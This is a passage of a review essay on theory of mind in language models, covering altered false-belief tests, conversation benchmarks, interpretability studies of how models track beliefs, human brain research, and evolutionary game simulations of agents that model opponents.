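This weakens the case against the models but doesn't overturn it. A model's failure on a story that people also get wrong can't show that the model lacks an ability people have. Some of the changes may confuse any reader because they depend on a physical detail that is easy to miss in a short text. Strachan and colleagues could not tell whether the errors came from following a familiar script or from overlooking what transparency implies. People succeeded on the other half of the changes, so a model's failures there still need explaining.

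The same study shows another way a right or wrong answer can mislead. In a test of faux pas, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. The test asks whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 did worse than people on this test, and Llama 2 did better.

GPT-4 mostly erred by not committing to an answer, perhaps because of how OpenAI had trained it. Of the 349 answers that Strachan and colleagues examined from the GPT models, only two stated that the character knew. Most of the wrong answers stated that the story did not give enough information. When the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that the character knew or did not know, GPT-4 answered every item correctly, which shows that it could draw the inference.

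Llama 2's success on the original faux pas test was partly misleading. The expected answer was "no" for every story, so a model inclined to describe people as ignorant would score well without working out what anyone knew. A false-belief task without a true-belief control has the same weakness. When the researchers ran further tests that varied how likely the speaker was to know, the results suggested that Llama 2 had such a bias.

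Scores can also mean different things for people and models because they have different limits. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2026), Winnie Street and colleagues report that GPT-4 matched adults overall on questions about nested mental states and beat them at the sixth order. Sixth-order questions are hard for people partly because they have to remember many names and relations. A language model has the whole text available while it answers, so its advantage may come from keeping track of these details more than from a better understanding of minds. Conversely, people may have an advantage on questions about a transparent bag because they know from experience that they can see what is inside.

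Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) observed in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that a growing number of tests had not brought researchers closer to agreement. Researchers disagree partly about what would count as success. A model that gives the same answers as people in every situation would satisfy someone who cares only about behaviour, but someone who cares about how the model reaches its answers would also want to examine its internal workings.

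### Harder stories and ten kinds of change

Researchers at Meta, the University of Washington and Carnegie Mellon University have also made the tests harder with a program called ExploreToM. It generates stories while tracking what each character knows, and searches for the stories that are hardest for models. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered only 9 per cent of the questions correctly, and some other models got every one wrong, according to The Decoder's *Language models still can't pass complex Theory of Mind tests, Meta shows*.

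The search looked for stories that would defeat models like GPT-4o, so the 9 per cent does not estimate how GPT-4o would do on ordinary stories. It does show that the near-perfect scores on simple tests did not extend to complicated ones. The models had even more trouble keeping track of events than answering questions about beliefs, so many of their errors may have begun with a failure to follow the story.

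The researchers then trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on ExploreToM stories, and its score on standard theory-of-mind tests rose by 27 points. To produce this gain, the training data had to include questions about minds as well as about the facts of the stories. The result complicates later tests because the stories are public, and a developer who trains a model on them could raise its scores substantially without making it better at understanding people outside such stories.

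Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, responded to the complaint that critics relied on a few chosen examples. They wrote seven basic stories and altered each in up to ten ways, five taken from Ullman. Controls and reversed versions brought the total to 1,088 questions. They tested six open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, first asking only for the answer, then asking for the character's belief after each sentence (chain-of-thought prompting). The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for the original stories and some of the altered ones.

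| Story | Answer alone | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Original false-belief story | 67 | 90 |
| Irrelevant details added | 67 | 79 |
| Question about another character | 72 | 77 |
| Information from a known trickster | 36 | 61 |
| Character filled or labelled the container | 46 | 50 |
| Transparent container | 39 | 44 |
| Character cannot interpret the label | 35 | 27 |
| "On" instead of "in" | 33 | 24 |

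Irrelevant details lowered scores only slightly, so the models were not failing just because the text was unfamiliar. They did worst when the change affected what the character could see or understand. Working step by step raised scores on the original stories and those with the trickster, but lowered them when the label was unreadable or the object sat on top of something.

Working step by step also lowered scores on one of the new kinds of story, which required an inference from someone's tastes. Esther receives a gift box from her parents and can tell by shaking it that it holds small sweets. According to the card, she will like them, and she once told her parents that she loves chocolate truffles and no other sweets, not even liquorice. She should therefore expect truffles, although the box holds liquorice. The models got 38 per cent of these questions right when they answered directly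 and 26 per cent when they worked step by step.

Some of the scores rest on very few answers. For the unreadable label, each model's score moves in steps of 12.5 points, which suggests about eight questions per model. Nickel and colleagues also collected no new data from people, so nobody knows how many of their stories would turn out as Ullman's did. The best of the six models, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, was already old when the study came out. It answered all the original questions correctly, but only 63 per cent of the whole set when it gave the answer alone and 70 per cent when it worked step by step. The study shows that good scores on standard stories were a poor guide to these models' performance on altered ones, but it does not show whether that is still true of the best current models.

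### Models that reason before they answer

Since late 2024, developers have released models trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested several of these models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude. They wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes, since newer models might have trained on the originals. They could also switch off Claude's reasoning, which let them compare its answers with and without it.

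The standard tests had become too easy. Every model got full marks on the first-order Sally-Anne stories, and only one made a mistake on the second-order version. On five of the seven altered stories, which had two questions each, Claude scored 10 out of 10 with reasoning on and 7 out of 10 with it off. In one of these stories, Jake puts toys in a shoebox and labels it "nike shoes" himself. With reasoning off, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes, saying that the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked why, Claude corrected itself, and they gave it partial credit.

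No model solved the remaining two stories. In one of them, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu returns and enters the room, the flower is in plain view, so the expected answer is that he will look on the suitcase. Claude's summary of its reasoning described the story as a classic false-belief task and gave the chest as the place Adu would look. The other story used a transparent bag and an aquarium, and only GPT-5 earned partial credit.

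De Haan and colleagues think that these two stories require the reader to picture the scene, which is easy for people but takes several steps of inference from text. Claude's description of the story suggests a second explanation, that it recognised a familiar plot and stopped looking for differences. The wording may also have contributed, because both stories end by stating that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, which is true but easy to read as a hint that he will make a mistake. De Haan and colleagues didn't test the stories on people, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure is due to the models rather than the stories.

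They also reproduce Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues' 2025 results on a reworded set of Sally-Anne-style stories. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "Effort" is a setting that controls how long an OpenAI model reasons.

| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77 | 59.5 | 68.3 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64 |
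| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64 |
| o1-preview | 100 | 36 | 68 |
| o1, high effort | 97 | 49 | 73 |

o1-preview failed almost two thirds of the controls, although its false-belief score alone would have made it look as if it had mastered the task. With more reasoning, o3-mini predicted more often that the character would be wrong, which raised its false-belief score and lowered its control score but left the average unchanged. For o1, by contrast, more reasoning raised the control score from 37 to 49 per cent and hardly affected the false-belief score. Even so, the reasoning models in this test used the shortcut of assuming that the character must be wrong, as GPT-3 did in Kosinski's study.

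These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the newer models in de Haan and colleagues' own tests did much better on Ullman's changes. Their conclusion that reasoning makes models more robust is plausible for the comparisons they made. The low scores on the controls are a reason to keep including true-belief stories in tests of later models.

### Who heard what in a conversation

A test called FANToM uses conversations instead of stories about moving objects. In a typical item, several people are chatting, one of them leaves, the others exchange news, and the absent person comes back. The model reads the whole conversation and then answers several types of question about who knows the news. Some ask what one person believes. Others ask for a list of everyone who knows the news or could answer a question about it. On the strictest measure, a model gets credit for a conversation only if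 it answers all these questions correctly, since someone who knows who heard the news should be able to answer in any format.

When Kim and colleagues introduced FANToM in 2023, GPT-4 scored 12.3 per cent on this measure, the best of any model they tested, while graduate students scored 87.5 per cent. De Haan and colleagues reproduce later results, including 44.4 per cent for o1-preview and 11.1 per cent for GPT-4o. In an informal rerun in mid-2026, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60 per cent.

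To save time and money, the rerun used 174 of the 870 sets of questions, chosen to keep the original mix of difficulty and length. With a sample of that size, chance could shift GPT-5.5's score by about seven points in either direction, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of twenty points. The rerun also replaced the original marking software with a language model, because the software could misjudge free-text answers. The old software marked the students' answers, so the comparison between them and the models is less exact. All four models have successors, which may have narrowed the gap further.

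Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly answered that a latecomer knew about a volunteering trip the others had discussed before he arrived. GPT-5.5 sometimes made the opposite error, leaving people off its lists unless the conversation stated outright that they had learned something. This resembles GPT-4's caution about the curtains. The models were better at choosing between two answers than at listing everyone who knew something, whereas people did about equally well on both. This suggests that people form one picture of the conversation and use it for every question, and that the models do so less reliably.

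Some items are faulty. In one conversation, Collin explains a family tradition while Elena is present. Elena leaves, Nina arrives and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin thinks Nina does not know about the tradition. One model answered that he thinks she does, because he has mistaken her for Elena. That answer arguably follows Collin's false belief more closely than the key does, but it counted as an error. If there are many such items, a perfect reader could not score 100 per cent, and better understanding could lower a model's score.

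Despite these flaws, the rise from 12.3 to 67.4 per cent is too large to dismiss. A rule about boxes and baskets is less useful in long conversations, and the strict measure rewards consistent answers, which many earlier tests did not. The best models of mid-2026 could usually keep track of who knew what in these conversations, though less reliably than the graduate students.

### What the gains owe to text and to reward

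These improvements cannot all count as evidence for the imitation route. Kosinski presented his results as a possible by-product of training on language, but ChatGPT-4 had also been through post-training, in which OpenAI used people's ratings to shape its replies. His study did not separate the effects of pretraining and post-training.

Reward plays an even larger part in training reasoning models. Developers reward them for solving problems whose answers a program can check, often in mathematics or programming. This may teach a model to list the facts, check each against the question and reconsider a hasty conclusion. These habits would also help it notice that Jake had labelled the box himself, even if no training problem mentioned beliefs.

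De Haan and colleagues suggest that reward mainly makes an existing ability more reliable. They rely on work by Yang Yue and colleagues, who found in 2025 that training with reward helped models find solutions that the pretrained model could already reach in some of its attempts. On this account, a model learns from text how beliefs work, and training with reward makes it apply that knowledge consistently. Claude's correction about the shoebox fits this idea, since asking "why?" was enough to bring out the right answer. Comparing Claude with its reasoning switched on and off shows what reasoning adds when the model answers. But the model has been through post-training in both settings, so the comparison cannot show what it had learned from text alone.

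De Haan and colleagues propose a better test, comparing a reasoning model with the pretrained model it came from and giving each many attempts at every problem. If the pretrained model sometimes reached the right answer, it would already have had the ability. False-belief tasks usually have only two plausible answers, so a model that guessed at random would get at least one right answer in ten attempts 99.9 per cent of the time. Researchers would therefore also have to check the reasoning in each attempt.

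These gains are not evidence for the selection route either, whatever reward adds, because the reward comes from a program that checks answers rather than from an opponent that adapts. The clearest evidence for the effect of text alone still comes from much weaker systems, such as the purely pretrained OLMo 2 model in the study of 41 open-weight models.

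## How language models compute their answers about beliefs

Two models can give the same answers on a false-belief test but compute them differently. Researchers can look for the difference in open-weight models, where they can read and change every weight and activation. They are considering three hypotheses.

- **Story templates:** the model has learned how Sally-Anne stories usually go and supplies the expected ending.
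- **A general mechanism:** the model tracks any record that may have gone out of date, such as a belief, a photograph or a saved copy of a list.
- **Machinery for minds:** some components of the model work on beliefs and other mental states and do little else.

These hypotheses lead to different predictions about a story in which a photograph, rather than a person's belief, is out of date. A template for stories about people who leave the room would not help a model with this story. A general mechanism would use the same components for the photograph as for the belief, while components specific to reasoning about minds would matter only for the belief. More than one hypothesis could be right, since a model might use different methods for different parts of one answer.

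### Reading beliefs from a model's internal activity

A language model holds a long list of numbers for each token and revises it in dozens of successive layers. Each layer contains attention heads, small components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model uses the numbers at the last token of a question to choose the first token of its answer.

In probing, researchers record some of these numbers for many texts and train a simple classifier to predict a property of each text from its numbers. If the classifier also works on new texts, the numbers carry information about that property.

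Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) probed Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in some versions but not in others. They followed each story with a statement, such as that the pitcher contains oat milk, and labelled it for whether it was true and whether the protagonist would believe it. Many attention heads carried information about whether the statement was true. Most were no use for predicting the protagonist's belief, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers predicted it with over 80 per cent accuracy.

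Zhu and colleagues interpret the label for truth as the model's own belief and conclude that the model represents the beliefs of self and others. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because it cannot distinguish what the model believes from what the story establishes as fact.

A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, but the child does not use the bones in her hand to work out her age when someone asks. To find out whether the information affects the model's answer, researchers have to change that information inside the model and check whether the answer changes.

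### Changing the activity to find causes

Zhu and colleagues did this by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern of numbers to a model's activity while it runs. They steered the most informative heads towards the pattern for a false statement that the character believes. Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33 to 66 per cent, while steering in random directions left it unchanged. Accuracy on the true-belief control fell from 95 to 85 per cent. The share of scenarios in which the model got both versions right rose from 31 to 58 per cent, so steering did more than make the model treat every character as mistaken.

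The same method worked less well on a DeepSeek model of similar size. False-belief accuracy rose from 47 to 74 per cent, but the share of cases the model got right in both versions rose only from 37 to 38 per cent. This pattern looks more like a new bias than better tracking of beliefs.

Activation patching can locate the cause of an answer more precisely. A researcher runs the model on two texts that differ in one respect, such as whether a character saw an object move, and saves the internal numbers from the first run. She then repeats the second run, replacing the numbers at one place with the saved ones. If the answer changes as expected from the difference between the texts, the numbers at that place help determine the answer.

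In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used patching to reconstruct the whole sequence of steps that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 appears to follow when it answers questions about characters' beliefs. In a story like theirs, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to report what Carla believes the cup contains.

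1. It marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story.
2. At the word for each drink, it stores the marks of the character and container that go with that drink.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it matches their marks against the stored ones and retrieves the mark "second drink".
4. In later layers, it uses that mark to fetch the word "coffee".

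Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. The last two steps are like looking up a book's shelf number in a catalogue and then going to the shelf.

The best evidence that the steps are separate came from a second story, which had new drinks and reversed the order of the characters and containers. Its correct answer was "tea", the first drink it mentioned. The researchers copied the numbers at the last token of this story into the run about Carla. Copying them after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", so the numbers already contained the word. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 made it answer "beer", which was wrong for both stories but was the first drink in Carla's. At those layers, the copied numbers must have carried the mark "first drink" rather than a particular word.

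So far the model has only tracked who put what where, which it would need to do for almost any story. Beliefs matter more when a sentence states that one character can see the other. Patching that sentence changed the answer from "unknown" to the name of a drink. Prakash and colleagues think the model uses another lookback to add what the observed character did to what the observer knows, but they could not establish exactly what information this lookback retrieves.

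It is hard to explain such an orderly procedure as the models simply remembering how a story ends. But the researchers examined only stories that the models answered correctly, so the procedure may not explain their mistakes. The stories also stated who could see whom, whereas a reader of the Sally-Anne story has to infer this from Sally's leaving the room.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

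Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, used matched versions of their prompts to compare beliefs directly with records that involve no mind. They mainly studied Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B and repeated some of the work on Google's Gemma 2.

| Task | The record is out of date | The record is current |
|---|---|---|
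| Belief | Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. | Alice watches Bob move the truck, then drives away. |
| Photograph | A photographer takes a picture of the truck, then Bob moves it. | Bob moves the truck, then a photographer takes a picture of it. |
| Python code | `b = a.copy()`, then an item in `a` changes. | `b = a`, then an item in `a` changes. |

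In Python, `a.copy()` makes a separate list that keeps its old contents when `a` changes. The statement `b = a` only gives the list a second name, so a change to `a` also appears in `b`. The model had to report where Alice would go, what the photograph showed or what `b` contained.

The researchers wanted to distinguish how the model detects that a record is out of date from how it finds the answer. In some pairs of prompts, they changed whether the record was out of date but swapped the locations so that the correct answer stayed the same. In others, they changed only the correct answer, or changed both. For each pair, they patched the output of one attention head at a time at the last token and measured how far the model's preference between the two answers shifted. Qwen has 1,920 heads, so each comparison produced 1,920 effects.

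For beliefs, the heads that responded to an outdated record were mostly in layers 29 to 35. Those that responded to a change of answer were in layers 36 to 46, and the two profiles had a correlation of only about 0.2. When both changed at once, the sum of the two profiles predicted the effects with a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.81 and 0.72 for each profile alone. In Gemma, the correlation for the sum was 0.99. The model thus seems to use largely separate components to detect that a record no longer matches the world and then to retrieve the answer.

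Largely the same heads detected divergence in all three tasks. The belief profile had a correlation of about 0.9 with the code profile and about 0.76 with the photograph profile. A high correlation shows that the same heads matter in both tasks, but a head could still perform a different function in each.

To test this, Sahin and colleagues selected 22 heads that detected outdated beliefs. They measured how these heads' outputs differed between current and outdated photographs, then added that difference while the model answered questions about beliefs. This pushed the model towards the wrong location by 23.2 logits more than a random push of the same size. A logit is the raw score from which a model computes a token's probability, and a shift of 20 logits multiplies the odds of one answer over another by nearly 500 million. The pushes derived from beliefs themselves and from code had effects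 of 20.9 and 15.6 logits, respectively.

The table shows all the combinations, with each effect given as a percentage of the effect of a push derived from the same task.

| Prompts | Push from beliefs | Push from photographs | Push from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100 | 111 | 75 |
| Photograph | 68 | 100 | 23 |
| Python code | 36 | 39 | 100 |

All the transfers worked better than random pushes, but some worked better than others. The push from code had a large effect on beliefs and a fairly small one on photographs. Sahin and colleagues had chosen the 22 heads for their effect on beliefs, which may partly explain why the pushes worked best on beliefs.

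Another experiment tested how detecting an outdated record affects retrieval. At layer 41, the researchers took the average difference between the model's activity on false-belief and true-belief prompts and added it to the activity on true-belief prompts. The later heads then drew more on the old location than the current one, and subtracting the difference from false-belief prompts had the reverse effect. But this difference is only part of what determines the answer. Adding it made the model name the old location in only 31 per cent of true-belief prompts, and subtracting it made the model name the current location in 5 per cent of false-belief prompts.

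In the stories, an outdated record always pointed to the first location mentioned, so the researchers could not tell from the stories alone whether the signal represented an outdated record or a position in the text. In the code, they could vary position separately. The outputs of the heads that detected divergence in the code depended mainly on whether `b` was a copy, and much less on where the answer appeared.

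### What the shared mechanism leaves open

These results count strongly against a template tied to the plot of the Sally-Anne story, since Python code has no characters or plot. Sahin and colleagues accept that a much more abstract template remains possible. All their prompts have the same structure, in which something records a state of the world, the world changes once, and the model has to answer a question about the record. They did not try the more varied stories that have caused models trouble in other tests, or questions about what one person thinks another believes.

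These experiments also do not rule out components specialized for reasoning about minds. They patched the heads only at the last token, by which time the model may already have worked out that Alice could not see the truck move. The code task requires no such inference, because the command itself determines whether the list will go out of date. A model might use specialized components to infer what a person has seen and then pass the result to a general mechanism. In the study by Prakash and colleagues, the effect of visibility sentences begins in much earlier layers, so researchers need to look there too.

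Searches across whole models have produced mixed results. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used a method from brain research to find the units in 11 language models that responded most strongly to ten stories about false beliefs compared with ten about outdated photographs. Switching these units off did not damage performance on theory-of-mind tests significantly more than switching off random ones. Switching off units chosen for their response to hard arithmetic did more damage. But on a mathematics test, switching off the units that responded least to hard arithmetic did the most damage, so the method may be bad at finding the units that matter.

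Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, tried again with 1,400 items covering beliefs, moral intentions, economic games and the meaning of remarks. In 20 models, switching off the units they found lowered scores on theory-of-mind tests slightly more than switching off the least responsive units. It also lowered scores on tests of what a speaker means beyond the literal words, which suggests that models reuse some components across social tasks. However, scores on a test of tracking objects fell about as much, so these components may not be specific to reasoning about minds either.

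None of this work establishes which stage of training produced the mechanisms, because the models that Zhu, Prakash, Sahin and their colleagues examined had all been through both pretraining and post-training. A general mechanism would, however, make the imitation route more plausible, because a model could also learn it from text about things other than false beliefs and then apply it to beliefs. For example, tracking outdated records helps a model predict text about old maps, superseded timetables and copied variables.

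### Do the model's predictions fit together?

A language model that tracked beliefs reliably could still lack a theory of how people behave. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) defines theory of mind as a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. This causal model should combine beliefs and desires systematically, apply across situations, and support inferences from mental states to actions and from actions to mental states. It does not have to resemble the one humans use.

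Muchovej and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on two tasks with the same logical structure. In the first, Jason stands beside a closed box, and a covered basket is about fifty steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. If he dislikes oranges and thinks the box holds only oranges, he should walk to the basket. Otherwise, he should stay at the box. In the second task, he is at a film festival, where one film starts in five minutes and another in ninety. The film genres correspond to the fruit, and waiting for the later film corresponds to walking to the basket.

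In both tasks, GPT-4o's predictions of what Jason would do agreed best with rules that combined his beliefs, his desires and the cost of each option, though the agreement was weaker for the films. The correct prediction in the first task was "box" 85 per cent of the time, so high agreement was fairly easy to achieve.

A single causal model should also give matching answers to matching questions in the two tasks. GPT-4o's predictions of actions in the two tasks had a correlation of only 0.48. When it inferred Jason's mental states from his actions, the correlation was 0.78 for what he believed and 0.18 for what he liked.

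The researchers then checked whether the model's inferences fitted its own predictions. Suppose someone sees an action *a*, already knows some of a person's mental states *n*, and wants to infer another mental state *m*. Bayes' rule gives

*P*(*m* | *a*, *n*) ∝ *P*(*a* | *m*, *n*) · *P*(*m* | *n*).

A mental state becomes more plausible the better it predicts the action. If GPT-4o predicts that Jason will cross the room only when he dislikes what he thinks is in the box, it should infer that dislike when he crosses the room. GPT-4o's inferences did not follow its predictions closely enough to suggest a single model behind both. Muchovej and colleagues also tried a more lenient check, in which they gave GPT-4o the mental states it had inferred and asked what Jason would do. It did not reliably predict the action it had just explained.

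The mismatch between the two tasks is weaker evidence than the failure to explain and predict consistently within one task, because a sensible person might walk fifty steps for a favourite fruit but refuse to wait another 85 minutes for a favourite kind of film. Muchovej and colleagues also used rules to represent human judgement, so their results do not show how consistent people would be.

They tested only one model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. According to *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (2026), models released before mid-2025 failed every task in a test that required them to act on what they and others knew, while newer models did as well as people at modelling others. Even the newest models failed to model their own knowledge unless they could first write out their reasoning. Given this improvement, the GPT-4o result may not apply to current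 models, but success on that test does not show that a model would pass the consistency checks.

### Does a general mechanism count against theory of mind?

Whether a language model that relies on a general mechanism has theory of mind depends on what the term means. It might mean giving the same answers as people, or also computing them the same way. Hu and colleagues add a stricter sense, in which that shared computation works like a theory of how minds cause behaviour. A model can match people's answers with a general mechanism. Whether using one means the model computes them differently from people depends on how people compute them.

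Some neuroscientists think people have a specialised mechanism for reasoning about beliefs. In 2003, Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher reported that the right temporo-parietal junction, an area towards the back of the brain, was more active when people read about false beliefs than about outdated photographs. In *The neuroscience of theory of mind* (2006), Saxe accepts Bloom and German's point that false-belief tasks also require general abilities. The dispute is over whether people need a specialised mechanism as well.

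One objection is that photographs are a poor comparison for false beliefs. In an example from *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks*, Julia thinks an ice-cream van is at the lake when it is at the town hall, so she is wrong about where the van is now. An old photograph of the van still correctly shows where it was at the time. The psychologist Josef Perner argued that a person can therefore answer questions about the photograph by remembering the past, without understanding that anything misrepresents the present. His objection also applies to Qwen, because a copied Python list is not wrong about anything. Heads that respond to both copies and beliefs may therefore detect only that something is old.

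The photograph stories may also be harder to follow. *False belief vs. false photographs* (Callejas, Shulman and Corbetta, 2011) found that these stories put a heavy load on working memory. Activity in the right temporo-parietal junction falls as that load rises, which could explain why its activity differs between the two kinds of story, even if the region has no special role in processing beliefs.

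The psychologist Jason Mitchell pointed out that a similar area is active when people redirect their attention in tasks that don't involve other people. *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind* (Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2009) used more detailed scans and found neighbouring but separate regions for redirecting attention and for theory of mind. *Topographical Organization of Attentional, Social, and Memory Processes* (Igelström, Webb and colleagues, 2016) scanned people during five social, attention and memory tasks. One part of the area was active in all five, and other parts were specific to particular tasks, including attributing beliefs. On this evidence, people may well use both general and specialised machinery.

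Brain scans have the same weakness as probes, because activity during a task does not prove that the task depends on it. Injuries provide evidence closer to that from patching. In *Testing the domain-specificity of a theory of mind deficit in brain-injured patients* (2007), Apperly, Samson and colleagues gave 11 patients a nonverbal task. A woman looks into two identical boxes and leaves, and a man swaps them. When she returns, she marks the box she thinks contains an object, and the patient has to realise that it is in the other one. In a matched version, a photograph taken before the swap provides the misleading clue.

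Patients had trouble with either both the woman's belief and the photograph or neither. Some of those who failed both did well on control tasks that made similar demands on memory and self-control. Apperly and colleagues suggest that these patients may have lost an ability to reason about representations of any kind. An injury can damage neighbouring mechanisms together, so the result does not rule out a mechanism specific to beliefs. But it makes the overlap between beliefs and photographs in Qwen seem closer to human thinking.

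A general mechanism is therefore weak evidence against theory of mind. The evidence would be stronger if a model treated people like photographs where the two differ. People, unlike photographs, can learn from a phone call, and their desires combine with their beliefs to produce actions. Sahin and colleagues' question about where Alice would go to find the truck supplied her goal, so it mainly tested whether the model could keep a record of her outdated belief. In a separate study, GPT-4o transferred inferences about beliefs between fruit and films far better than inferences about desires. This would be expected from a system that tracks records well but has only part of a theory of behaviour, though neither study ran both kinds of test on the same model.

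## When evolution favours modelling other minds

A language model can learn about minds from text because the people who wrote it could already reason about them. The first people with this ability had no text to learn from, and most explanations of how they got it involve natural selection. Researchers disagree about whether the ability helped mainly in outwitting rivals or in working with partners. Fossils cannot settle the question, so some researchers simulate populations in which agents with different degrees of theory of mind play games, and those that score well leave more offspring.

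### Rivals or partners

In *The social function of intellect*, Humphrey (1976) asked why apes can solve hard problems in laboratories when he knew of no wild ape that needed such reasoning to survive. The gorillas he watched for two months in the Virunga mountains had plenty of food and few predators, and did little but eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees fish for termites with probes, but they learn the technique by trial and error or by copying an older animal.

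Humphrey proposed that the hard problems came from other members of the group. An animal that wants to change a companion's behaviour has to predict the companion's reaction, while the companion makes its own predictions. If animals that outwit their companions leave more offspring, each generation will face cleverer rivals than the last. Humphrey called this a ratchet and expected it to stop only when intelligence became a burden, probably because social disputes took up too much time.

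In 1988 Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten published *Machiavellian Intelligence*, a collection whose title gave the competitive hypothesis its name. The hypothesis is that social intelligence evolved because it helped individuals deceive and manipulate one another. Humphrey took a less ruthless view. He thought the chief role of creative intelligence was to hold society together, and that sympathy, a tendency to adopt a partner's goals as one's own, tempered the selfishness of social animals.

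In 2007, Henrike Moll and Michael Tomasello accepted that competition could explain the intelligence of other primates, but argued that human societies depend on collaboration, communication and teaching, which require a new kind of intelligence. They named this intelligence after the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who had stressed these activities. The review *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* (2017) objects that monkeys and apes also live in cooperative groups, which protect them from predators. It also objects to explaining one species separately when a general explanation might do.

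### One round of hide and seek

In *Theory of Mind*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) designed simulated players called k-ToM agents to compare simple and sophisticated minds. A 0-ToM agent attributes no mental states and tracks only how often its opponent chose each action. A 1-ToM agent assumes that its opponent is a 0-ToM agent and works out what that opponent has come to expect. A 2-ToM agent assumes that its opponent could be either a 0-ToM or a 1-ToM agent and infers which from the opponent's choices. In general, a k-ToM agent models its opponent as a learner of some order lower than k.

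In hide and seek, the hider goes left or right and the seeker looks left or right. Suppose that the winner gains a point and the loser loses one. A 0-ToM seeker has seen the hider go left in seven rounds out of ten, so it expects left again with a probability of 0.7. It values looking left at

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = +0.4

and looking right at −0.4.

The agents do not always choose the option they value more. They follow a rule called softmax, which makes the better option more likely as the difference in value grows, and a noise setting determines how often they choose the worse one. The difference is 0.8 in this case, so with noise of 0.4 the seeker looks left with probability

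1 / (1 + *e*^(−0.8/0.4)) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−2)) ≈ 0.88.

A 1-ToM hider that has worked this out does best by going right. It expects to win with probability 0.88 and lose with probability 0.12, for an average payoff of +0.76. But if the seeker is really a 2-ToM agent, and knows that the hider is a 1-ToM agent with the same noise, it can predict that the hider will go right with probability 0.98.

| Player | What it predicts | Its best choice | Payoff it expects |
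|---|---|---|---|
| 0-ToM seeker | The hider goes left with probability 0.70 | Look left | +0.40 |
| 1-ToM hider | The seeker looks left with probability 0.88 | Go right | +0.76 |
| 2-ToM seeker | The hider goes right with probability 0.98 | Look right | +0.96 |

The agents in the simulations know less about their opponents. They have to estimate their opponents' noise and speed of learning as well as their order. Suppose the 2-ToM seeker thinks the hider is equally likely to be a 1-ToM agent, which would go right with a probability of 0.98, or a 0-ToM agent, which would go left with a probability of 0.88. The overall probability that the hider goes right is then only 0.55, and the seeker's expected payoff falls from +0.96 to +0.10. An agent of higher order has more such possibilities to tell apart. Devaine and colleagues call this an informational cost, because it comes from the difficulty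 of the inference and would exist even if brains used no energy.

The worked round simplifies the 0-ToM agent slightly by using a plain count of the opponent's past choices. In the simulations, the agent allows for the possibility that its opponent's habits are changing, so it does not weigh all past choices equally. Its estimate matches a plain count only if it assumes that those habits never change.

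### Selection in two games

Devaine and colleagues paired agents of orders 0 to 4 in every combination and repeated each match 500 times. They used the average payoffs after 512 rounds to calculate how the share of each order would change over the generations. In hide and seek, every order beat all the orders below it, though by less when the gap was wider. The 0-ToM agents were nearly always wrong about what a 1-ToM opponent would do next. They died out first, followed by orders 1, 2 and 3 in sequence, leaving only the highest order available.

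The cooperative game was the "battle of the sexes". Two friends want to spend an evening together, but one prefers a concert and the other a football match. Each would most like to go to their own favourite together, but would rather join the other than end up alone.

In this game, agents were not at a disadvantage when they had a lower order of theory of mind than their partners. A 0-ToM agent predicted a 1-ToM partner well, since the partner had no reason to surprise it. 1-ToM agents with higher-order partners earned the highest payoffs. Two 0-ToM agents failed to coordinate, as did two 1-ToM agents. Identical partners can fail, for example, when both give way at once and each goes alone to the other's favourite event.

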